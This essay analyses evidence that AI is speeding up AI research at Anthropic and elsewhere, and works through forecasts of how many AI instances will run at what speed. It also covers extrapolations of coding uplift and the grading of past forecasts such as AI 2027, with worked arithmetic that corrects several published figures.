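The main public result comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the newer rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on progress in mathematics.

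Anthropic's own estimate, in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. An outsider who could test only public models would have seen less acceleration.

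METR also concluded, from all the evidence it saw, that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. There was some disagreement within METR's team, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

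A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that the growth of training compute had not sped up, which rules out the most obvious one. It estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, though it called this number very uncertain and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times the old pace without AI. The uplift from AI is then

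$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.7,$$

somewhat less than the headline figure of 2. Most of it came from AI assisting researchers, not from AI doing research on its own.

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and models may have improved less on other work. Naam similarly complains that benchmarks in general favour clear-cut tasks over messier real jobs. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, progress could speed up again as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident about this.

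Any ratio of this kind also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level. If points became easier to gain near the top of the scale, the ratio would exceed 1 even if nothing about the research had changed.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

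METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it model access and tokens. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also criticised Anthropic's public risk report in August for understating the acceleration. The study persuaded many readers to expect faster progress, but they can examine little of it for themselves beyond the benchmark trend.

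### How 12 and 2 can both be sincere

METR also saw informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

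An employee could honestly answer 12 while the company's pace only doubles. Suppose the employee is thinking of the tasks AI helps with, and that these now take a twelfth of the time. If they made up 70% of the job before AI and the rest takes as long as ever, Amdahl's law gives an uplift for the whole job of

$$\frac{1}{0.3 + 0.7/12} \approx 2.8.$$

Greenblatt's formula implies that making researchers 2.8 times as fast makes research about 1.8 times as fast if computing power stays the same. The 70% figure is invented, but it makes a twelvefold gain on individual tasks consistent with METR's estimate for the company.

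Tasks that people do only because they have AI widen the gap between how much it speeds up their work and how much it speeds up progress on the next model. In a study of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers in August 2025, 27% of the work they did with Claude was work that nobody would otherwise have done, according to HotNews' *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. People who measure their speedup by estimating how long their current work would have taken without AI count these extra tasks in full, even if they contribute little to the next model.

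The two figures also cover different periods. Staff gave the answer of 12 in October 2026. A few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half as much. METR's ratio of 1.9 describes progress over the year since October 2025. A model that finished training in July can't have benefited from tools that researchers got in the autumn.

Sincere answers can still be wrong, as the 2025 trial showed. If 12 were the true uplift for all of Anthropic's researchers, Greenblatt's formula would imply that research was 3.9 times as fast, well above the top of METR's range, which is 3. Applied in reverse to the AI uplift of 1.7, the formula gives a researcher uplift of about 2.6, close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 from the code figures. The match is encouraging but not strong evidence, because it depends on Greenblatt's exponent and on two uncertain estimates for different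 months. A researcher uplift of 2 to 3 is still a much better starting point than 12 for forecasting Anthropic's progress.

### Other tests for faster progress

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined whether AI progress had sped up across the industry, using four measures, including Epoch AI's own index and METR's time horizon. Progress on three of the four sped up around when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The fourth, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warns that the measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

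This earlier acceleration coincided with a new way of training models, at a time when AI contributed far less to research than it does now. A jump in the trend alone therefore doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development. METR needed the internal evidence on compute and other causes to make that case for Anthropic.

The same caution applies to the figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of unseen text before any further training. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. The fall became much steeper in 2026. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 represents the same uncertainty as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.8 the same as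 a choice among 2.2.

The change looks especially sharp because the loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact. The set of test text is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could affect comparisons with the oldest models.

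The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. Without a figure for AI's share, we can't calculate an uplift from the steeper fall.

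## Forecasting future speed and numbers of instances

Forecasters have used three main starting points to estimate how fast AI will work in future years: the computing used to train a model, the chips a company will have, and the recent growth in uplift, meaning how much AI speeds people up. The first two give a number of instances and their speed. The third gives a date by which uplift will reach a chosen level.

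### Reusing the computing that trained the model

Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a model has enough chips to run very many copies. Jacob Steinhardt used this fact in his 2023 forecast of "GPT2030", a hypothetical leading language model of 2030.

He started with GPT-3, which took $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train and needs $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP to produce a token. The training budget would therefore pay for

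$$\frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{3.5 \times 10^{11}} \approx 9 \times 10^{11}\ \text{tokens}.$$

At the human thinking rate of 500 tokens a minute, that is 1.8 billion minutes of thought, or about 3,400 years. This conversion counts all 8,760 hours in a year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so Steinhardt's 3,400 years equal nearly 15,000 working years.

He then scaled the figure up to 2030 in four steps.

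1. One projection of past trends put the largest training run of 2030 at $4.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, and the forecasting site Metaculus had $2.3 \times 10^{27}$. Steinhardt took the middle on a logarithmic scale, $10^{28}$, which is about 33,000 times GPT-3's budget.
2. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for getting the most out of a training budget, model size and the amount of training text should both grow with the square root of the budget. A larger model costs more to train and more to run, so its size cancels out, and only the extra text adds human-years. The square root of 33,000 is about 180, which turns 3,400 years into 620,000.
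3. GPT-3 was about four times too large for its budget by the same rule. Correcting for that gives 2.5 million years.
4. Developers may run short of text. In a pessimistic case the amount would grow only 8-fold instead of 180-fold. If models wrote their own training text, which takes extra computing, the factor could reach 300. Steinhardt settled on 100.

His final estimate is 1.8 million human-years, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. The last step, $3{,}400 \times 4 \times 100$, actually gives 1.36 million. Reaching 1.8 million would take a factor of about 130 instead of 100, though the difference is trivial next to the range.

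Steinhardt's median forecast for speed was 42 tokens a second, five times the human thinking rate. He spent more than ten hours on data about model sizes and chips, and his main conclusion was that he was very uncertain. He chose five because he thought users would gain little from anything faster. His range of 0.5 to 20 times human speed covers only the middle half of the outcomes he thought possible, and he suspected even this was too narrow.

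### Can 360,000 agents do a year's work in three days?

Steinhardt derived two scenarios from these numbers. In the first, 1.8 million copies run at five times human speed, and each does a year's work in 2.4 months. In the second, 360,000 copies run at 125 times human speed, and each does a year's work in three days.

The second conclusion contradicts his own rule for exchanging copies for speed, by which one copy that runs $k^2$ times as fast replaces $k^3$ ordinary ones. Going from 5 to 125 times human speed is a 25-fold increase, so $k$ is 5 and each fast copy replaces 125 slow ones. The same chips could then run

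$$\frac{1{,}800{,}000}{125} = 14{,}400\ \text{copies}.$$

Running 360,000 copies would take 25 times as many chips. Steinhardt seems to have divided the number of copies by five instead of the total output.

| Arrangement | Copies | Speed relative to a person | Human-years of work per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed | 1.8 million | 5 | 9 million |
| High speed, same chips | 14,400 | 125 | 1.8 million |
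| High speed, as Steinhardt described it | 360,000 | 125 | 45 million |

The 14,400 fast copies would still do 14,400 years of work in three days, which could be very valuable for an urgent problem. But they would need 2.4 months to do 360,000 years of work, and the slower copies would do 1.8 million years of work in that time. Communication delays between chips would probably make the tradeoff even worse.

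The first conclusion also depends on an unstated condition about training time. The 1.8 million years are a fixed amount of work that takes as much arithmetic as a whole training run, so the chips could finish it in 2.4 months only if they could train the model in that time. Elsewhere in the same forecast, Steinhardt allows up to 1.2 years for training and gets 1.5 million copies at human speed. Those chips could run 300,000 copies at five times human speed, or 2,400 at 125 times. The 300,000 copies would take 1.2 years to do the 1.8 million years of work.

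Steinhardt checked the figure of about a million copies against demand. ChatGPT had 13 million daily users in January 2023, and if each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, the model wrote about 50,000 person-days of text a day. With 20 times as much use, the developer would need to run a million copies at human speed to serve its customers. He also noted that copies of a model can pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. A million copies would gather a million days of experience every day, or about 2,700 years (he rounds it to 2,500).

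The need for human supervision could limit how much of this work is usable. Steinhardt guessed that GPT2030 would need a person to reset or redirect it once every several human-equivalent days, or every several hours at five times human speed. If 300,000 copies each needed ten minutes of attention every five hours, supervising them would take 30,000 people working full-time.

The method also counts one token from the model as one token of human thought. Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimate that GPT-5 needed around 340,000 tokens to do an hour of human work, which is 11 times as many as a person thinks in an hour. If GPT2030 also needed 11 times as many tokens as a person, its 1.8 million years would shrink to about 160,000.

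### From millions of copies to hundreds of millions

Holden Karnofsky had made a much larger estimate by the same method. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, draws on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needed for human-level AI with the brain as its guide. Karnofsky assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, take $10^{30}$ FLOP to train, and need $10^{14}$ FLOP/s to run. The training budget would then run one copy for

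$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 300 million years. The essay describes this as several hundred million copies running for about a year each. Steinhardt quotes the figure as 100 million, which is too low.

Even so, the two forecasts use similar figures for the compute needed to run a copy. Steinhardt's numbers imply that GPT2030 needs about $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s to think at human speed, less than twice Karnofsky's figure. Karnofsky assumes 100 times more training compute, which explains nearly all of the gap between 1.8 million and 300 million copies. Steinhardt would expect a developer with that much compute to train a model ten times as large, which would take ten times as much compute to run, so he says his estimate would have been closer to 18 million. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is also only a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report.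 Using her estimate would reduce his 300 million copies to 30 million, not far from Steinhardt's 18 million.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the same reasoning in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The same chips couldn't run as many instances at 100 times human speed as at 10 times. If a company's chips could run 2 million instances at 10 times human speed, Steinhardt's rule implies that they could run only about 63,000 at 100 times.

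The method is attractive mainly because it needs few inputs. Its weak point is the assumption that a company will have as much computing capacity for running models as it used in its last training run. The company might rent more chips once it has a valuable model to run, or it might need most of its chips to train the next model.

### Budgeting the chips

The second method is to forecast the number of chips directly and then decide how many of them will run AI workers. The best-known example is the compute forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario, in which Dean projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed. He estimates the number of chips in four steps.

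1. The world had AI chips equal to about 10 million H100s in March 2025. Dean expects chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to turn out 1.65 times as much chip area, which together multiply the stock by about 2.25 a year. That makes 100 million H100 equivalents by December 2027. He expects advanced packaging and fast memory to limit production, and sees plenty of spare capacity for making the silicon itself.
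2. The leading company's share of the world's stock grows from about 5% to between 15% and 20%. It has 15 million H100 equivalents on average in the last quarter of 2027.
3. It spends 6% of this, or roughly a million H100 equivalents, on running AI researchers. Dean keeps the share low because the researchers' experiments need chips too. He gives experiments 35%, and thinks a larger AI workforce would mostly wait for them.
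4. The AI researchers run on a chip the company has designed for inference, which does as much arithmetic as 100 H100s and reads memory as fast as 200. The budget buys 10,000 of them.

Memory then determines how many copies fit and how fast they run. Dean works this out for the start of 2027, when the company has 4,000 of the chips and a model with 10 trillion weights. At four bits each, the weights take up 5 terabytes. Each conversation of 20,000 tokens adds about 25 gigabytes of intermediate results. One chip can hold the weights and 440 conversations, which total 16 terabytes. It has to read all of this once to generate the next token in every conversation. The chip reads 720 terabytes a second, so each copy generates 45 tokens a second.

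Dean then assumes that the company will want more speed than this, and settles on 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. He doesn't spell out the arrangement, but the numbers fit if each set of weights is spread over four chips that together serve 300 conversations:

$$\frac{4 \times 720}{5 + 300 \times 0.025} \approx 230\ \text{tokens a second}.$$

The 4,000 chips make 1,000 such groups, which together run 300,000 copies. Each copy is five times as fast as in the slowest arrangement, yet total output drops by only 13%. Steinhardt's rule would predict a drop of more than half. Dean's drop is so small partly because he leaves out the delays between chips.

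By the last quarter of 2027, the company has 10,000 chips, and better algorithms have shrunk the model to 2 trillion weights. Dean's table for that quarter lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, but his summary gives a million copies at 50 times human speed, which he equates with 500 words a second. That is about 670 tokens a second, so the total output in the summary is 2.6 times that in the table. If people think at Steinhardt's 500 tokens a minute, the table's 430 tokens a second is 52 times human speed, which agrees with the summary's "50 times". For 500 words a second to be 50 times human speed, a person would have to think 600 words a minute.

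The table's figures come to 258 million tokens a second, or 22 trillion a day. Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI was already producing about 19 trillion a day for all its users in autumn 2025. Twenty-two trillion tokens a day would match 8 million people working eight-hour days at GPT-5's 340,000 tokens per human-hour, or 93 million at the human thinking rate.

Dean's estimates depend much more on the length of the conversations than on the size of the model. If the model had stayed at 10 trillion weights, 10,000 chips in the earlier arrangement would run 750,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, and output would be only a third lower. But an agent with 200,000 tokens of files and earlier results in its context needs ten times as much memory, so a chip in the slowest arrangement would have room for 44 copies instead of 440. The 6% is the least certain input. Dean describes his projections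 of chip production and ownership as informed forecasts, but calls the split of computing within the company a best guess.

The next table converts each forecast into the number of people thinking around the clock whose output the AI would match. The conversion uses a training time of 1.2 years for Steinhardt's forecast and one year for Karnofsky's.

| Forecast | Copies | Speed relative to a person | Human-speed equivalents |
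|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 2030 | 300,000 | 5 | 1.5 million |
| Dean's table, late 2027 | 600,000 | 52 | 31 million |
| Dean's summary, late 2027 | 1 million | 50 | 50 million |
| Karnofsky, around 2036 | 300 million | 1 | 300 million |

Dean's table gives a total about 20 times Steinhardt's, for a date three years earlier. A factor of five comes from the model, because GPT2030 would need about 21 trillion FLOP per token and Dean's late-2027 model needs 4 trillion. The remaining factor of four comes from the hardware, even though Dean counts only 6% of the company's chips.

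### Extrapolating uplift

Neither of these methods shows whether the copies will be good enough to do the work. The third method starts from AI's current effect on people's work and estimates how long that effect will take to reach a given size.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used it to forecast the "automated coder", which they define as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three work at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

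Their simple version of the model has three inputs: the coding uplift today, the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and the time that uplift *minus one* takes to double. They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so only the part above 1 is AI's contribution. If uplift is $U_0$ now and the gain doubles every $d$ months, it reaches $U^*$ after

$$t = d \times \log_2 \frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}.$$

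Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings:

$$t = 5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21\ \text{months},$$

or until May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months it takes 15 months, until November 2027.

The 3.5-month doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But the last survey came after the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Eli Lifland and colleagues adjusted for this by using the date when a model that good would have arrived on trend, which stretches the seven months to about a year. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference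 to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

His starting value of 2 is also a compromise. The staff survey in April averaged 4, Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and Kokotajlo treated the 1.04 from METR's second trial as roughly a lower bound. The table varies one input at a time.

| Uplift now | Doubling time in months | Uplift needed | Months until automated coder |
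|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 25 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 13 |
| 1.04 | 5 | 20 | 44 |

Raising the target from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. Today's uplift matters much more than the target if it is close to 1, because at an uplift of 1.04 the gain of 0.04 has to double almost five times to reach Kokotajlo's starting point.

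An automated coder with a coding uplift of 20 would make research an estimated 2.3 times as fast if computing power stayed the same. This assumes that researchers spend half their time coding. The formula that Kwa applied to Anthropic converts the coding uplift into a researcher uplift of about 4.5, and Greenblatt's formula converts that into the research speedup. AI that also helped with the thinking would speed up research further.

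### Why not extrapolate time horizons or revenue?

The group's earlier forecasts extrapolated METR's time horizons, which are easier to measure than uplift. But it is hard to know what horizon an automated coder would need. Suppose an AI has a horizon of 16 hours that doubles every four months. It would reach a horizon of one working month in 14 months, one working year in 28 months, and ten working years in 41 months. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite horizon is the right threshold. Plausible uplift thresholds, by contrast, are only a few months apart.

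The trend may also slow down or speed up. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives one reason it could slow down, which is that the supply of chips, money and researchers can't keep growing at the same rates forever. It also gives two reasons the trend could speed up. AI may accelerate its own development, and a system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. People who disagree about that last argument forecast very different dates from the same data.

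Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, and a half to a third as long on typical tasks inside AI companies. The horizon on the easily checked tasks is therefore 40 to 60 times as long as on the company tasks, a difference equal to nearly two years of growth at a doubling time of four months. The essay's author had expected the gap between the easily checked tasks and METR's to be only fourfold. For work inside AI companies, Naam finds a larger gap than Redwood does. He calculates that 80% horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real research tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

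Revenue is at least public, and customers soon stop paying for work they can't use. At the end of 2025, the leading AI company's revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. The AI Futures Project extrapolated this growth and found that revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. But it would reach $10 trillion 20 months earlier, and nobody knows which level of revenue corresponds to a given ability. Growth rates are also unstable. Todd attributes the recent acceleration in AI revenue to Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, and expects that Anthropic's growth might now slow to the rate of the whole field. Revenue also rises when a company moves chips from research to customers, without any change in its models.

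Uplift has the clearest threshold of the three but the worst data, because trials have become hard to run and people misjudge their own speed. If people exaggerated their gain by a constant factor, its doubling time would be unchanged. For example, if the true gain were always a third of the reported one, Anthropic's survey answers of 1.25 and 4 would correspond to true values of 1.08 and 2. The gain would still have grown 12-fold, and the starting point would be Kokotajlo's figure of 2. But if people exaggerate more as they grow fonder of their tools, the true gain is growing more slowly than the reported one.

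The October polls of Anthropic's staff averaged about 12, according to The Indian Express. A gain that rises from 3 in April to 11 in October doubles about every 3.2 months, in line with the faster of the two trends, although the polls asked different people different questions. But a forecast starting from 12, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, would have predicted the automated coder by January 2027. It is safer to take only the growth rate from self-reports and the starting level from another source.

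The doubling time could also change. In the group's full model, it shortens as AI takes over more of the coding. But Brendan Halstead thinks uplift may stop rising, even while technical skill improves, if companies can't trust what their AIs do or tell them.

Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date for the automated coder. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the parameters for all three and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

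### Revisions after METR's report

In November, less than three months after its August update, the group revised its forecasts again because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that METR's figures imply. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

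The new forecasts are mostly for a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather keep its AIs than a team of the best human researchers. Extrapolating self-reported uplift puts this milestone in mid-2028. A straight-line projection of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median moved to February 2027. Adding a second condition, that AI's effect had been 1.2 in May, moved the result later again, because that condition implies slower growth.

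All the members now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in an acceleration can shift such dates substantially. The spread from February 2027 to mid-2028 supports his warning, because one group produced all these dates from largely the same evidence.

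### How to state a forecast

A forecast of AI speed needs five things before anyone can use it or check it.

1. Name a single quantity, such as serial speed, throughput, worker-equivalents or uplift. Copies and speed draw on the same chips, so "a million copies at 50 times human speed" should come with the total tokens per second.
2. Give the yardstick as a number. For human speed this is a rate in tokens a minute, and for worker-equivalents it is the tokens per human-hour and the hours in a working day.
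3. Give a range and its probability. Steinhardt's range for speed covers half of his expected outcomes, while the one from Denain and colleagues for OpenAI's workers covers 90%, so their widths aren't comparable.
4. State the conditions. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and Steinhardt's fivefold speed assumes that operators run their chips for maximum total output.
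5. Set a resolution date, and say who will measure the result and how.

When a forecast is vague, readers have to define its terms themselves. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define "powerful AI" more precisely before it could give Anthropic's prediction a probability of about 6%. Steinhardt's speed forecast needs less clarification. It could be stated as a 50% probability that, on December 31, 2030, the most capable language model on public sale will produce between 4 and 170 tokens a second on its standard service, as measured by Artificial Analysis, with a median forecast of 42. The forecast would apply only if operators still run their chips mainly for total output.

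Redwood Research also asks forecasters for predictions about the years before the main event. The uplift model produces such predictions. Starting from 2 in August 2026, coding uplift should reach 5 by June 2027 if the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and about 8 if the gain doubles every three and a half months.

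## Checking past forecasts of AI capability

Many predictions about 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, though it is too early to score forecasts for 2027 and beyond. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies earned much more, and their models solved much harder mathematics, than most forecasters expected. Other predictions, including early ones about how much AI would speed up research, overestimated the pace of progress.

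### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs a resolution rule, which states in advance how to decide whether it came true. The annual State of AI Report (2026) gives each of its predictions an event, a threshold and a deadline, does not change the wording afterwards, and grades the predictions in the next edition. Of the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partly right prediction counts as half a hit.

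A hit rate means little unless we know how likely the events were. Getting 48% right would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance, but poor if each had an 80% chance. The State of AI Report says that most of its predictions were unlikely to come true, but it gives no probabilities to check this against. Many of the events it got wrong did happen, but after the deadline. For example, it predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, and this happened after the year had passed.

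If a forecaster gives probabilities, a scoring rule can reward them for being right and for knowing how sure to be. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = (p - o)^2.$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. Saying 100% would raise it to 0.30, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25. The rule is called proper because she can't improve her expected score by saying anything other than what she believes. For numerical forecasts, a simple test is to count how often the answer falls inside the stated range. About 80%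 of a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the answer.

These methods are awkward for a scenario that puts dates on a long series of events, since an event that comes three months late would just be a miss. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told such a story, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They grade it with a pace multiplier, the ratio of actual to predicted progress. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI got there in October, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Reality therefore took six months to cover two months of the scenario:

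$$\frac{2\ \text{months}}{6\ \text{months}} \approx 0.33.$$

Since the dates are given only to the month, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.5. A company's valuation also jumps when it sells shares, so a single valuation is only a rough guide to pace. For a benchmark, the pace is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so progress was 0.19 times as fast as predicted.

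### The record of *AI 2027*

The scenario's authors have compared it with events three times in 2026, and each time they measured something different.

| Date | Authors' result | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 65% of the predicted pace | Numerical predictions for 2025, averaged by category |
| August | Roughly 70% to 90% | A revised list, without some of the older predictions |
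| November | Five months ahead, if METR is right | Only how much AI is speeding up AI progress |

In a note added in November 2025, the authors said that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI to take off, but that their median dates were later. So a pace below 100% doesn't show that they expected faster progress than occurred.

The multiplier is useful for adjusting the scenario's dates. The authors published the scenario 21 months before January 2027, when its takeoff begins. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would start in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. In February the authors thought even this was too soon, because they expected computing and staff to grow more slowly, and they shifted the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

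The 65% average combined very different results. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and computing power was mostly on schedule. But Second Thoughts, a critic of the scenario, pointed out that the gain in uplift, which matters most to the scenario's story, was only 17% of the predicted gain, and objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that leading AI companies' revenue had since passed the prediction.

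By August, average progress had moved closer to the scenario's predicted pace. At 65% of that pace, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered 5.9 months of the scenario. At 80%, the middle of the August range, the 16.5 months to mid-August covered 13.2. The 7.5 months between the end of 2025 and mid-August therefore covered about 7.3 months of the scenario, which is almost exactly the predicted pace.

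Some of the rise was real. The scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion. But the authors also changed the list of predictions in August. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the slow SWE-bench one, and the late-2025 predictions about computing. They also began to estimate uplift separately for public models and models that companies use internally. Nobody has published the August grade on the February list, so we can't tell how much of the rise was due to the new list.

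In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They took METR's study of Anthropic to imply that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 is higher, at 1.9, but it covers only *software* research. Overall progress also depends on computing power, which AI does not yet speed up. If half of progress normally comes from software, a software speed-up of 1.9 makes overall progress only 1.45 times as fast, and reaching 1.7 would take a software speed-up of 2.4.

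Within nine months, the authors went from judging uplift one of the scenario's worst misses to judging it ahead of schedule. AI became more useful to researchers in that time, but the evidence also changed. In February the authors had only surveys and one trial, and in November they had METR's conclusions from inside a company, based partly on models the public couldn't use. Some of the apparent jump in 2026 may be progress that outsiders couldn't see before.

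That conclusion depends on METR being right. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that METR's report "is missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, so it is unclear how much of it came from AI. Being ahead on this one measure also doesn't put the whole scenario ahead, and its authors have published no new overall grade since August.

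### Authors as their own graders

*AI 2027*'s authors also chose which predictions to count, how to average them and what the true values were. The averaging method alone makes a large difference. The February result was 58% to 66% when they averaged within categories first, but averaging all 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower numbers because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing, which they consider less central.

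It can even be unclear what was forecast. One published graph of expected time horizons contained an error. METR's measurements of the 80% horizon were moving at 66% of the pace of the line on the graph, but at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the model that was supposed to have produced it. The forecast had clearly missed if judged by the graph, but could fairly be called on track if judged by the model.

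None of this suggests that they graded themselves generously. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), gave a more favorable result: essentially everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, about a month late. That would be around 0.8 times the predicted pace, although the check included qualitative predictions, which are easier to satisfy.

Naam, another outsider, is far harsher. He calculates that the original scenario overestimates the length of real-work tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. But the scenario's time horizons were for METR-style software tasks, and he compares them with success rates on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The authors had warned that the gap between the two could be large. Naam's figure is a good reason not to apply the scenario's horizons to everyday work, but it doesn't show that the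 forecast was wrong about METR-style tasks.

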